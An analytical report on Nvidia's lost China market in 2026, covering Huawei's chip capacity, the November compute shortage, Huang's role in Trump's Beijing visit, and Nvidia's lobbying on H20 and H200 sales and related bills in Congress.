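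Its claim that Chinese companies had little interest in buying the H200 is less convincing, because ByteDance and Tencent took the chips as soon as Beijing let them. The evidence suggests that Chinese customers wanted the chips but the government rationed them.

The software evidence is more worrying for Nvidia. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, trained its early models on Nvidia chips. Since its V4 model, DeepSeek has supported Huawei's Ascend platform alongside Nvidia's, according to 快科技. Such work makes it cheaper for other companies to switch, and they will not have to repeat it if US policy changes again.

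### How many chips Huawei can make

Huang's forecast of an "extraordinary year" for Huawei looks right for its AI chips. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research and news company, estimates that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million high-end AI accelerators for data centres in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. It expects Huawei to take more than half of the domestic market. If that means more than half of the Chinese vendors' shipments, Huawei would ship at least 1.06 million.

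The growth rate implies that Chinese vendors shipped about 900,000 such chips in 2025, while IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese cards. The two firms evidently count different products, and DIGITIMES leaves out weaker ones. The difference between the DIGITIMES forecast and IDC's 2025 total is therefore not a measure of growth.

The output is still small by world standards. DIGITIMES puts the Chinese vendors' share of global shipments at about 13% by units. Wccftech cites estimates, without naming their source, that the best American AI chips are roughly five times as powerful as Huawei's. On those estimates, even two million Huawei chips in 2026 would provide only 4% of the computing power that Nvidia supplies. They would match 400,000 top American chips, so the comparison assumes that Nvidia ships the equivalent of about 10 million. Two million is a generous figure for Huawei, nearly twice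 the minimum that DIGITIMES' forecast implies.

Huawei's main limit is manufacturing. It cannot use TSMC and depends on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. US and allied restrictions keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, so it has to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines. Each pass takes time on scarce equipment and adds another chance of a defect, which reduces the number of working chips per wafer. Huawei can partly compensate by linking more chips together, but that increases the number of chips it needs.

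Memory is another constraint. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of the world's supply, and in December 2024 the US government restricted its sale to China. Huawei announced in September 2025 that it had developed its own. It still has to produce that memory in quantity, because the supply limits how many AI chips it can complete, however many processors SMIC makes.

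### The shortage of November 2026

In the week of the CNBC interview, Huang also told Fox Business that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence". Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'* attributes the claim in its headline to him as well. That claim goes well beyond what he told CNBC, and it helps his case for looser controls, because there is little point in withholding chips from a country that already has enough.

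Six months later it was clearly untrue. An analyst at the Malaysian bank Maybank told Kok and colleagues that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity in November, and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. A factory that close to its limit cannot increase output to meet new orders. Huawei could sell everything SMIC produced and have an extraordinary year, but still leave customers waiting.

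The US remote-access rule of 16 November made the shortage worse by threatening the capacity that Chinese companies rented abroad. Two days later Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that losing advanced computing power could delay a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned the next day that the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-east Asia.

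But the shortage predated the rule. Chinese companies were already scrambling for overseas capacity, and the output figures show why. By IDC's count, foreign companies supplied about 2.4 million of the 4 million cards shipped in China in 2025. If Chinese vendors' shipments of all cards grew by 136% in 2026, the rate DIGITIMES forecasts for high-end ones, they would rise from 1.65 million to 3.9 million. That would replace nearly all the foreign cards but leave almost none to meet growing demand. Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue, by comparison, grew by 92% over the year to April 2026. The newest Chinese chips are more powerful than the H20, so computing power would rise faster than the number of cards, but probably not fast enough to meet demand.

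The shortage will affect some Chinese companies more than others. The Maybank analyst expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to do best because they invested early in their own data centres and hardware. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax would have to rent computing power from those rivals.

Beijing could have eased the shortage. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report of 5 November that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter the mainland from Hong Kong. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so the shipment would have added about a quarter to the computing power inside China, roughly estimated as equivalent to 2.3 million H100s. China's government evidently accepted a serious delay to its AI companies to protect the market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Huang's account, which attributes the loss of the market to American policy, leaves out that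 decision.

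## What Huang did in Beijing and what the visit settled

In May 2026, Nvidia lacked import approval for its H200 chip, and only China's government could grant it. Five days before he spoke to CNBC, Huang was in Beijing with Trump as part of a delegation that met President Xi and Premier Li Qiang. The visit did not bring the approval, and neither government included chips in its list of results.

### The late addition

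On Monday 11 May the White House named 16 executives who would travel with Trump. Huang was not on the list, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reprinted from the New York Times. UPI's *U.S. business leaders to travel with Trump for China trip* reported that Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, could not go.

| Field | Executives on the first list |
|---|---|
| Technology | Tim Cook (Apple), Dina Powell McCormick (Meta), Elon Musk (Tesla) |
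| Chips and components | Jim Anderson (Coherent), Sanjay Mehrotra (Micron), Cristiano Amon (Qualcomm) |
| Finance and payments | Larry Fink (BlackRock), Stephen Schwarzman (Blackstone), Jane Fraser (Citi), David Solomon (Goldman Sachs), Michael Miebach (Mastercard), Ryan McInerney (Visa) |
| Aircraft and engines | Kelly Ortberg (Boeing), Larry Culp (GE Aerospace) |
| Agriculture | Brian Sikes (Cargill) |
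| Gene sequencing | Jacob Thaysen (Illumina) |

Huang brought the number of executives on the trip to 17. Trump had taken 27 to China in 2017, according to JBizNews' *Trump Brings Nvidia's Jensen Huang Onto China Trip*. It was not unusual for a chip executive to be in this group, and Huang had already accompanied Trump to the Middle East and the United Kingdom, but the way he joined this trip was odd.

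Semafor reported, citing people familiar with the conversations, that Huang and Trump had earlier discussed how Nvidia's presence might draw unwanted scrutiny to the trip. Many Republicans in Congress opposed the chip sales, and one of the sources said staying at home would spare everyone "awkward conversations". If that is right, Huang's absence from the list was at least partly a precaution, and the press reports of a snub were misleading. Huang had told CNBC the week before that going would be "a privilege".

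There are three accounts of how Huang rejoined the trip. A person familiar with events told Semafor that Trump telephoned Huang on Tuesday morning, 12 May, after seeing reports that he was not coming. Trump wrote on social media that CNBC had "incorrectly reported" that Huang was not invited, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang joins Trump on Air Force One*. Unnamed Nvidia sources told the Chinese business publication Caixin that the company had arranged the trip two days in advance, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). This last account would put the arrangement at about the time the White House published a list without him, which is possible but hard to reconcile with a surprise telephone call.

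Huang flew to Alaska and boarded Air Force One during a refuelling stop in Anchorage. The White House confirmed this, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang joins Trump's trip to China at last minute* (Feng and Ji, 2026), and journalists photographed him on the tarmac. He boarded on Tuesday evening US time, which was already Wednesday 13 May in Beijing, so accounts give both dates. Nvidia said only that he was attending at Trump's invitation "to support America and the administration's goals".

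In November the trip became a political problem. *Despite Denial, Trump Was Told on Trip to China About Spying* (Haberman, 2026) cites unnamed people who say that, shortly before Huang boarded, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Trump of intelligence that Huang was in a relationship with a woman believed to be a Chinese spy. Trump says he had not heard about it at the time, and the White House disputed the account, according to Raw Story's *Trump's denial about Chinese spy derailed by new Air Force One detail* (2026). China denies the spying allegation. *Trump Asia trip* (Stanton, 2026) found no public evidence that Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence. Senate Democrats have since begun to examine his unexpected return to the delegation, the Korea Daily (2026) reported.

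### Two days in Beijing

On the way to China, Trump promised that his "first request" to Xi would be to "open up" the country to the executives on board, according to Quartz (2026). Trade negotiators were already preparing the economic results at a meeting in South Korea on 13 May, according to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the Preliminary Outcomes*, and they settled the specifics in further talks.

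Most of Huang's official events took place on Thursday 14 May. He attended the welcome ceremony at the Great Hall of the People. Xi then received the American executives, and Trump introduced them one by one, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets U.S. entrepreneurs accompanying Trump on China visit* (2026). Xi told them that China's door would "only open wider". The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said "15 to 17" chief executives spoke about their companies' issues at Thursday's meeting between the presidents, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. The delegation included 17 executives, so Huang very probably spoke, though neither account names the speakers.

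Premier Li Qiang, who heads China's government, also met the group at the Great Hall. He promised to listen to foreign companies' concerns and help solve their difficulties, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier meets representatives of U.S. business community* (2026). ANI's *Stable China-US trade ties benefit "both countries and world*, citing a Chinese foreign ministry release, lists Nvidia among the companies there. These were group meetings, and the official accounts don't mention Nvidia's own case.

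Huang also attended the welcome banquet, and Fudan University's analysis includes an Associated Press photograph of him there. That day he told the state broadcaster CCTV that he hoped Trump and Xi would build on their good relationship to improve ties, according to *Nvidia CEO hopes Trump and Xi will improve two-way ties, CCTV says* (Baptista, 2026). Away from the officials he was a celebrity, and the Associated Press later reported that onlookers had mobbed him.

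### What an executive can get from a state visit

Executives who join a presidential delegation get a few minutes with people who are otherwise very hard to reach. Both governments can use the delegation to show which companies they favour and to announce purchases. Boeing gained the most from this visit. China approved an initial purchase of 200 of its aircraft, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and Trump told reporters that as many as 750 could follow.

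Huang could ask for help in Beijing, but no executive there could grant a US licence, and even Trump could only ask China to approve imports.

But Beijing could have given the H200 the import permission it lacked. The White House says that China renewed the expired listings of more than 400 American beef facilities, which need them to export to China. These listings are a similar kind of permission, and they also illustrate how such permissions work. At the Chinese foreign ministry's briefing on 15 May, a New York Times reporter said that China's customs website had shown about 600 approved American slaughterhouses the previous morning and had marked roughly 400 of them invalid by the evening. The spokesperson referred the question to the "competent Chinese authorities".

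So Chinese officials were willing to settle import permissions around the visit when it suited them. Beijing probably did not want to approve the H200 yet. Lack of time or access is a poor explanation, because officials had known about the chip since December and Huang was in the building.

### What officials said about chips

Greer gave the clearest American statement, telling Bloomberg Television that the subject "was not a major topic of discussion at the bilateral meeting" and that the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls" (Hunnicutt, 2026). He said that whether to allow H200 imports would be a "sovereign decision" for China, and that Beijing sometimes sees American technology as a threat to the growth of its own industry.

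Trump was less consistent when a reporter on the flight home asked whether advanced chips such as the H200 had come up. In Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), he first answers, "It didn't come up", then praises Huang and the chip, and a few sentences later says, "yeah, it came up". He says China chose not to buy because it wanted to develop its own chips, but that "something could happen on that".

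The two men may have been describing different conversations. Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026) has a time stamp equivalent to 8.13 on Friday morning in Beijing, before Trump's meeting and lunch with Xi that day at Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound, so Greer can only have been speaking of Thursday. They were also answering slightly different questions. Export controls are American rules, which China might have asked Trump to relax. The H200 had already passed that stage, and only China's decision to buy remained. Trump could have raised the chip over lunch, or Huang could have raised it on Thursday, without anyone negotiating over the controls. Or Trump may simply have changed his answer because the second one sounded better for Nvidia.

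No US official promised anything further. The Commerce Department declined to comment on the licences during the visit, but its secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told a Senate hearing in April that China's government was not letting companies buy the chips, to keep investment in its own industry. According to Fudan University, Rubio acknowledged to NBC News that Trump had allowed some chip sales, but said it would be "dumb" to sell leading technology to a country that could copy it and move ahead.

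China said even less. The New York Times asked whether the two leaders had discussed export controls on semiconductors. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) records Guo's reply that China has often made clear its "principled position on U.S. export of chips to China". His reply neither confirms nor denies that the leaders discussed the controls.

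The two governments' written results are more useful than any of these answers, and neither list includes the H200. China's Ministry of Commerce published five preliminary outcomes on 16 May, covering tariffs, two new boards for trade and investment, agricultural market access, wider two-way trade, and aircraft. The White House list includes Boeing, at least $17 billion a year of farm purchases, and Chinese promises on rare earths, the metals that many electronic components need. The lists could include subjects the presidents hadn't discussed. Trump said that he and Xi had not talked about tariffs, yet tariffs come first on the Chinese list because the trade teams dealt with them. The teams' results don't include chips either.

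The new Board of Trade is unlikely to help Nvidia either. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, thought the two boards might be the summit's most important result because officials could use them to settle disputes quietly. But the White House restricts the trade board to "non-sensitive goods", and a chip that needs a national-security licence is unlikely to qualify.

*What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the muted discussion of chips surprising, given the impasse over the H200 and Huang's presence. Analysts had expected Chinese officials to complain about the export controls, according to ABS News Service's *China Holds Back Nvidia AI Chip Purchases Despite Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). Chips may have received little discussion because neither side had much to ask for. Washington had already licensed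 the H200, and Beijing was in no hurry to buy it. It would also have been awkward for Beijing to press for better chips while trying to make Chinese companies use domestic ones.

### The H200 before and after

On 14 May, the day of the ceremony, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 (full story in Aaj News, *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, 2026). Two of the report's unnamed sources said that each approved customer could buy up to 75,000 chips. Ten companies could therefore have bought 750,000, worth $22.5 billion at an assumed $30,000 each, though the volume cap in the US rules might have kept them well below that.

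Nvidia says it had held some of the licences since February, before the summit. Reuters identified some of the buyers but did not report a new American decision. Still, the timing made the licences look like a result of the summit, and Fudan University's analysis treats them as part of a shift that the meeting appeared to begin.

| | 12 May, before the visit | 20 May, day of the interview |
|---|---|---|
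| US licences for the H200 | Nvidia holds some, the first from February | No new decision announced |
| Chinese import approval | None | None |
| H200s delivered to China | None | None |
| Data-centre computing sales to China in Nvidia's forecast | Left out | Left out |
| RTX 5090D V2 gaming card | Not on China's customs ban list | On the list since 15 May, according to the *Financial Times* |

Trump acknowledged on the way home that China had not bought the H200, so the evidence for the lack of progress does not depend on anonymous sources. Caixin's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026) reported two days after the interview that Nvidia was still unsure whether China would ever buy it. Lenovo publicly confirmed that it had approval to sell the chip in China, but only unnamed people have described the size of each customer's allowance.

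The same is true of most of the details of what held up the orders. One of Reuters' sources said that Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, partly because of a change on the American side that the source could not specify. Another described pressure within China to block the orders or vet them closely. Beijing had also been uneasy about the chips passing through the United States, where someone might tamper with them. Fudan University's analysis attributes much of the delay to these American conditions and criticises US officials for presenting it as China's choice. The conditions probably made approval less attractive, but they did not rule it out, since Beijing let in small batches that summer while the 25% tariff and the American testing still applied.

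Nvidia's position in China did worsen in one way during the visit. On 15 May, the last day of the trip, China added the RTX 5090D V2, a version of Nvidia's top gaming card made for the Chinese market, to a customs ban list, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Trivium China's *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026). Huang had joined the trip amid hopes of opening the Chinese market to a different Nvidia chip. The timing of the ban may be a coincidence, since customs lists have their own timetable.

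## How Nvidia lobbied over chip sales to China

By May 2026 Nvidia had Washington's permission to sell the H200 in China and needed only Beijing's. In the previous year, the Trump administration had reversed its restriction on the H20 and then approved the stronger H200, both times after heavy lobbying by Nvidia. Congressional leaders, however, had agreed by early December 2026 to put limits on chip sales to China into law.

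### Huang's argument

In The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke describes Huang as the most determined American advocate of selling AI chips to China. His case runs roughly as follows:

1. Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep writing software for American platforms, above all CUDA.
2. Developers who cannot buy them will turn to Huawei, which will spend the extra revenue on better chips and software.
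3. America's lead in AI depends partly on how much of the world builds on American technology.
4. Export controls that keep Nvidia out of China therefore weaken the American lead.

Huang's argument would describe only a loss to Nvidia without his claim about what America's lead consists of. He usually illustrates that claim with a five-layer cake of energy, chips, data centres, models and applications. In October 2026 he said that America should compete "at every single layer, not just the model layer" (Nusca, 2026, *What Nvidia’s CEO told Fortune about China*). His critics tend to judge the lead by who has the best models and the most computing power to run them. A shipment of H200s to ByteDance could therefore strengthen the United States by Huang's measure and weaken it by theirs, so the two sides can disagree about the policy even when they agree on the sales figures.

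In April 2026 Huang told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". A month later he told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" it. Listeners who had accepted his April warning would naturally take the second remark as proof that the controls had failed.

Supporters of the export controls always expected Nvidia to lose sales in China, and many of them wanted it to. They deny that the lost sales made the United States lose its lead, and Huang's remark about Nvidia's market share cannot show whether they are right. Nvidia had not won the market back by the time he spoke, even though the United States had loosened its rules.

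### Scarce computing power

China's AI companies have money, engineers and electricity, but they cannot get enough advanced chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that funding had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on high-end chips was. If he was right, each Nvidia chip sold to China eases the shortage that most limits the Chinese rivals of American AI companies.

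Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, has argued that Huawei produces too little computing power to fill the gap Nvidia would leave.

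This objection also weakens Huang's claim that bans finance Huawei. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power in a year and Chinese factories can make only 60. With no imports, the companies buy all 60. If Nvidia sells them another 20, they have a third more computing power, and Huawei and the other Chinese chipmakers still sell everything they make, though Huawei might have to charge a little less.

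The result changes once Chinese factories can make 100 units, because the companies then have all they want without Nvidia, and 20 imported units replace 20 Chinese ones. Huang's claim is therefore weak while Huawei is short of manufacturing capacity and stronger once it has enough. China was much closer to the first case during the shortage of November 2026.

Nvidia's reply concerns the longer term. EconoTimes reports that Huang warned restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, with guaranteed customers while it improved. Paul Triolo, an American analyst of China's technology policy, has argued for years that the controls pushed Chinese companies to work with domestic suppliers they would otherwise have ignored. Guaranteed orders do make it easier for a chipmaker to pay for new factories. But US and allied restrictions on the machines Huawei would need to buy limit it more than money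 does, and Huang says little about those machines in his argument.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, was the most prominent official to take Huang's side. He argued in 2025 that shutting American companies out of China would give Huawei a large home market from which it could expand abroad. If Huawei had spare chips, it could offer them to governments in the Middle East or South-east Asia, but it had few in 2026.

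### Beijing's plans for its own chips

Huang's first premise depends on Chinese developers choosing their own chips. Critics reply that Beijing will push them towards Chinese suppliers whatever Washington allows Nvidia to sell, and will use American chips only until it can do without them. On this view, the United States gives up computing power in exchange for a few more years of Chinese developers using CUDA.

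Events in the summer of 2025 support the critics. On 15 July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a blunter version of Huang's argument, telling CNBC that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The *Financial Times* later reported that Chinese leaders found the comments insulting and that officials responded by discouraging purchases of the H20.

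Huang concedes part of the point. He told Fortune that he expected a "natural tension" between the two governments that "lasts a long time", but that Nvidia still "could be of great service" to China. Even partial access has some value to him, because if Beijing lets in a fifth of the chips its companies want, their engineers have a reason to maintain their CUDA code. DeepSeek has kept supporting Nvidia's platform alongside Huawei's.

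China planned to make its own chips before the export controls began, so unrestricted sales would probably have slowed the move to Huawei without stopping it.

### Nvidia's interest in the answer

Nvidia would earn more under the policy Huang recommends, and Thorbecke notes that for a long time ordinary self-interest was enough to explain his advocacy. In her opening statement at the Senate hearing of 3 December 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk", according to Hendrix's transcript. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, asked whether "supposedly American companies" could handle such technology without permanent oversight.

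Anthropic also has something to gain from its position, since its models compete with Chinese ones and a shortage of chips holds those rivals back. Either side could still be right, so checking its claims against what happened is more useful than judging it by its interests.

Huang's record on this issue is poor. He used to say with certainty that Nvidia's chips were not being diverted to China and that the country was not using American chips to train its weapons, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). In nearly 12 hours of questioning on 1 December, he mostly answered that he did not know or did not recall. Two days later he told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

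Concerns about military use have also become harder to dismiss. A Chinese university with links to the defence establishment bought H200s, the chip Nvidia had lobbied to sell, through a third party in September and October 2026, according to procurement notices seen by the news agency AFP and cited in the Al Jazeera article *Trump heads to China amid Nvidia scandal* (2026). A US licence would exclude such a buyer, but the notices do not establish whether the chips came from licensed shipments or from smugglers.

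Nvidia maintains that it complied with the export controls. In response to the charge that he puts Chinese customers ahead of American ones, Huang told Fortune that Nvidia provides "the best, the soonest and the most" to American companies and competes abroad with what it is allowed to sell there. His claim about the best chips is true for licensed sales, because Blackwell remains barred from China.

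### Registered lobbying

US law requires companies to report every quarter what they spend on lobbying Congress and federal agencies. The reports list the bills and subjects they lobbied on, but not the amount spent on each.

| Period | Nvidia's reported spending |
|---|---|
| 2024 | about $0.7 million |
| 2025 | $4.9 million |
| October to December 2025 | $1.44 million or $1.46 million |
| January to March 2026 | $1.29 million |

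The annual totals come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, which puts Nvidia's 2025 lobbying spending at seven times its 2024 total. Quiver Quantitative, a data company that tracks lobbying filings, lists two slightly different amounts for the last quarter of 2025, possibly because Nvidia amended its report.

Much of the increase followed the H20 restriction of April 2025. Zafar's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* links one quarter's spending directly to Nvidia's efforts to resume sales to China. Nvidia spent almost 30% of the year's total in the final quarter, when Congress was finishing its defence bill and Trump was deciding on the H200.

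Nvidia's $4.9 million in lobbying spending is very little for a company of its size. Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, Amazon $17.89 million and Microsoft $9.36 million. Nvidia's total would buy about 160 H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each, and is about a thousandth of the $4.6 billion of H20s it sold in the quarter before the April restriction. Even a slim chance of reopening the market would have justified the spending.

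The money paid for lobbyists who knew chip policy and Congress. According to Legis1, a news service on Congress, Nvidia's lobbyists include Stewart Barber, who had represented Intel on export controls, and Zachary Isakowitz, who had lobbied for the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group. Another, Flynn Rico-Johnson, had spent eight years working in Congress, including for Senator Amy Klobuchar.

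Nvidia's own filings don't show all of its lobbying effort. Tim Teter, its general counsel, helped direct a lobbying campaign of nearly $10.5 million at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he has long been a board member, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026). The campaign gave Nvidia's position industry-wide backing by urging lawmakers to preserve chipmakers' ability to sell technology to China. The sum doesn't belong in Nvidia's own total, because the association represents many chipmakers with Chinese customers.

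Anthropic, which is on the other side of the debate, spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 lobbying on export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards and other issues, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* reported that both companies were outspending Nvidia by then.

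### Access to Trump and the Commerce Department

Huang's most valuable asset in Washington was his access to the president, which the filings do not list as a separate item. He met Trump at the White House shortly before each of the two decisions on chip sales to China. Few companies can take a licensing problem to the only person who can overrule every department involved.

Nvidia also lobbied Lutnick's Commerce Department, which issues the licences. CBS News' sources said that Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Lutnick. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026) reports that Teter oversaw Nvidia's government affairs team from its California headquarters, and that executives described him and Huang as "like brothers".

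Frequent contact can easily be innocent, because a company applying for licences must discuss them with the people who grant them, and officials need technical information that only the manufacturer has. The contacts would matter more if Lutnick spent much less time with officials who had national-security concerns than he did with Teter. CBS News said in its headline that the push overrode such concerns, and Al Jazeera reported that Trump approved the H200 despite objections from China hawks in both parties.

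### Investment pledges

Trump likes to announce large investments in American factories, and Nvidia gave him one on 14 April 2025, when it said that it and its partners would produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years. The figure is the value of the equipment, much of it bought by customers, not the amount Nvidia itself would invest.

The pledge did not save the H20. Officials told Nvidia the same day that the new licence requirement would last indefinitely. Huang's personal appeal had also failed. He had attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, earlier that month, and NPR reported on 9 April that the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the chip after Huang promised more American investment. The government told Nvidia that same day that it would need a licence.

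The pledge may have helped Nvidia later by giving Trump a reason to treat it as a partner, but nobody has produced evidence of a quid pro quo. In late October 2025, Huang also spoke publicly about contributing to Trump's White House ballroom.

### The bills in Congress

A president can bar chip sales that his predecessor approved, so both Nvidia and its opponents care about legislation. The fight has centred on the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Members try to attach measures to it that might never pass alone.

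| Bill | What it would do | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American customers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips | Left out of the defence bill in December 2025 |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced chips sent abroad | Leaders have agreed to attach it to the new defence bill; not yet law |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and let Congress block other licences | Leaders have agreed to attach it to the new defence bill; not yet law |

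Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, and the Senate put it in its version of the 2025 defence bill. Nvidia argued that it was not making Americans wait to serve China, so the measure would restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist. Microsoft, one of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the act. In December congressional leaders left the act out of the final bill.

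*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied for that result with White House backing. At the Senate hearing a year later, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. That is close to Nvidia's entire lobbying budget for 2025, which also covered quantum computing, energy and competition policy, so Banks must have overstated its spending on the bill. White House opposition probably mattered more than the lobbying. Some of the bill's substance still took effect in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security required exporters to certify that H200 sales to China would not delay American orders.

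Nvidia had also been lobbying on the Chip Security Act, which it named in its filing for the last quarter of 2025. Beijing had already questioned whether the H20 contained hidden features, and Nvidia worries that an American law requiring chips to report their location would give Chinese officials a much better reason to reject them. Supporters answer that Nvidia cannot control its products after a sale, so someone needs to know where they are.

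Banks returned in 2026 with the AI OVERWATCH Act, and in July he got it into the Senate's new defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Besides the ban on Blackwell-class sales, the act would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips and give Congress 30 days to block any licence for other advanced chips. The H200 would still qualify for case-by-case review, but Nvidia would have to persuade Congress as well as the Commerce Department.

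Mills (2026) reported in September, in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, that the two companies had asked the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. On 30 November, the day before Huang's first hearing, Nvidia changed its public position and said it would support efforts by Congress to limit chip transfers, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). It also promised to make companies that rent out computing power verify their users' identities and locations. Banks questioned the change at the Senate hearing, asking Huang, "Now you're saying you're for it?"

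Scott, whose committee oversees export controls, was the last of the lawmakers who had to agree to the chip measures. He backed them for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. The agreed package includes a third bill, the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. That bill targets Huawei's manufacturing, where Huang's argument about protected markets is weakest. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, and Trump has to sign it.

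Nvidia's lobbying budget does not explain why it won in 2025 and was losing in 2026. At its first-quarter rate, Nvidia would have spent about $5.2 million in 2026, slightly more than the year before. Its political position was much worse, because the November revelations about Huang had made it politically damaging for members of either party to side with Nvidia.

### The H20 reversal, July and August 2025

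After the government imposed the licence requirement in April 2025, Huang campaigned against it in public. In Taipei in May, he called the export controls a failure. He met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later, Nvidia announced that it was applying again to sell the H20 and that the government had assured it that it would get licences.

The Commerce Department issued no licences for several weeks. Huang returned to the White House on 6 August, and the department began issuing them two days later. On 11 August Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% of the revenue in return for the licences, and that Huang had negotiated him down to 15%. AMD accepted the same share for its own China chip, the MI308.

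Trump's description of the haggling is the best evidence that Huang's access mattered. No published rule contained the 15% share, and no agency had publicly proposed one. The president and a chief executive agreed on the figure, and the licences went ahead. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called the deal a "dangerous misuse" of export controls, according to Legis1. Even a supporter of the sales might accept that he had a point. A payment to the Treasury would not make the H20 safer if the chip threatened national security, and there was no good reason to charge for the licence if it did not.

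The trade talks are another possible explanation for the July decision. That spring China had restricted exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them, which American carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. The two governments reached a truce in June. Lutnick then linked the H20's return to the agreement on magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had used the chip in the negotiations. If so, Trump might have released the H20 in July even if he had not met Huang.

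Both explanations can be partly right. The truce explains the timing of the July promise well, but it poorly explains the later delay and the 15%. Huang's second visit explains those. His argument may also have helped make the H20 restriction negotiable, because a government trades away a restriction more readily once its own officials have begun to doubt its value. By then, Sacks and Lutnick were repeating Huang's reasoning in public.

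Nvidia gained little from its lobbying success. Beijing discouraged purchases, and H20 sales in the quarter ending 26 October were about $50 million, roughly 1% of their level before the restriction. A 15% share of that would have been about $7.5 million.

### The H200 approval, December 2025

Nvidia now wanted permission to sell a better chip. Before meeting Xi in South Korea at the end of October, Trump said they might discuss Blackwell, but afterwards he said they had not. Early in November he said the most advanced chips would be for Americans, and officials turned to the H200 as a possible compromise.

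Huang met Trump to discuss export controls a few days before the announcement, after months of lobbying, according to Nusca. On 3 December he also visited the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, according to a photo caption on the news site NOTUS. The final text of the defence bill, published on 7 December, left out the GAIN AI Act. The next day, Trump approved H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25% cut of the sales.

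Within a week, Nvidia had avoided a law it opposed and gained a permission it had sought. The timing suggests that its lobbying influenced the decision, but officials may already have been working on it for weeks before the meeting. The choice of chip is better evidence of Nvidia's influence. Beijing had rejected the H20, and Nvidia needed a product that Chinese companies would still want. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, and a government thinking only about security would have had little reason to allow such a large increase.

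But Nvidia did not get everything it wanted. It still could not sell Blackwell chips to China, and the 25% charge was higher than the 15% on the H20. Trump also extended the same approach to AMD and Intel, whose chief executives were not as close to him on this subject. That fits a general change of policy better than a favour to Huang.

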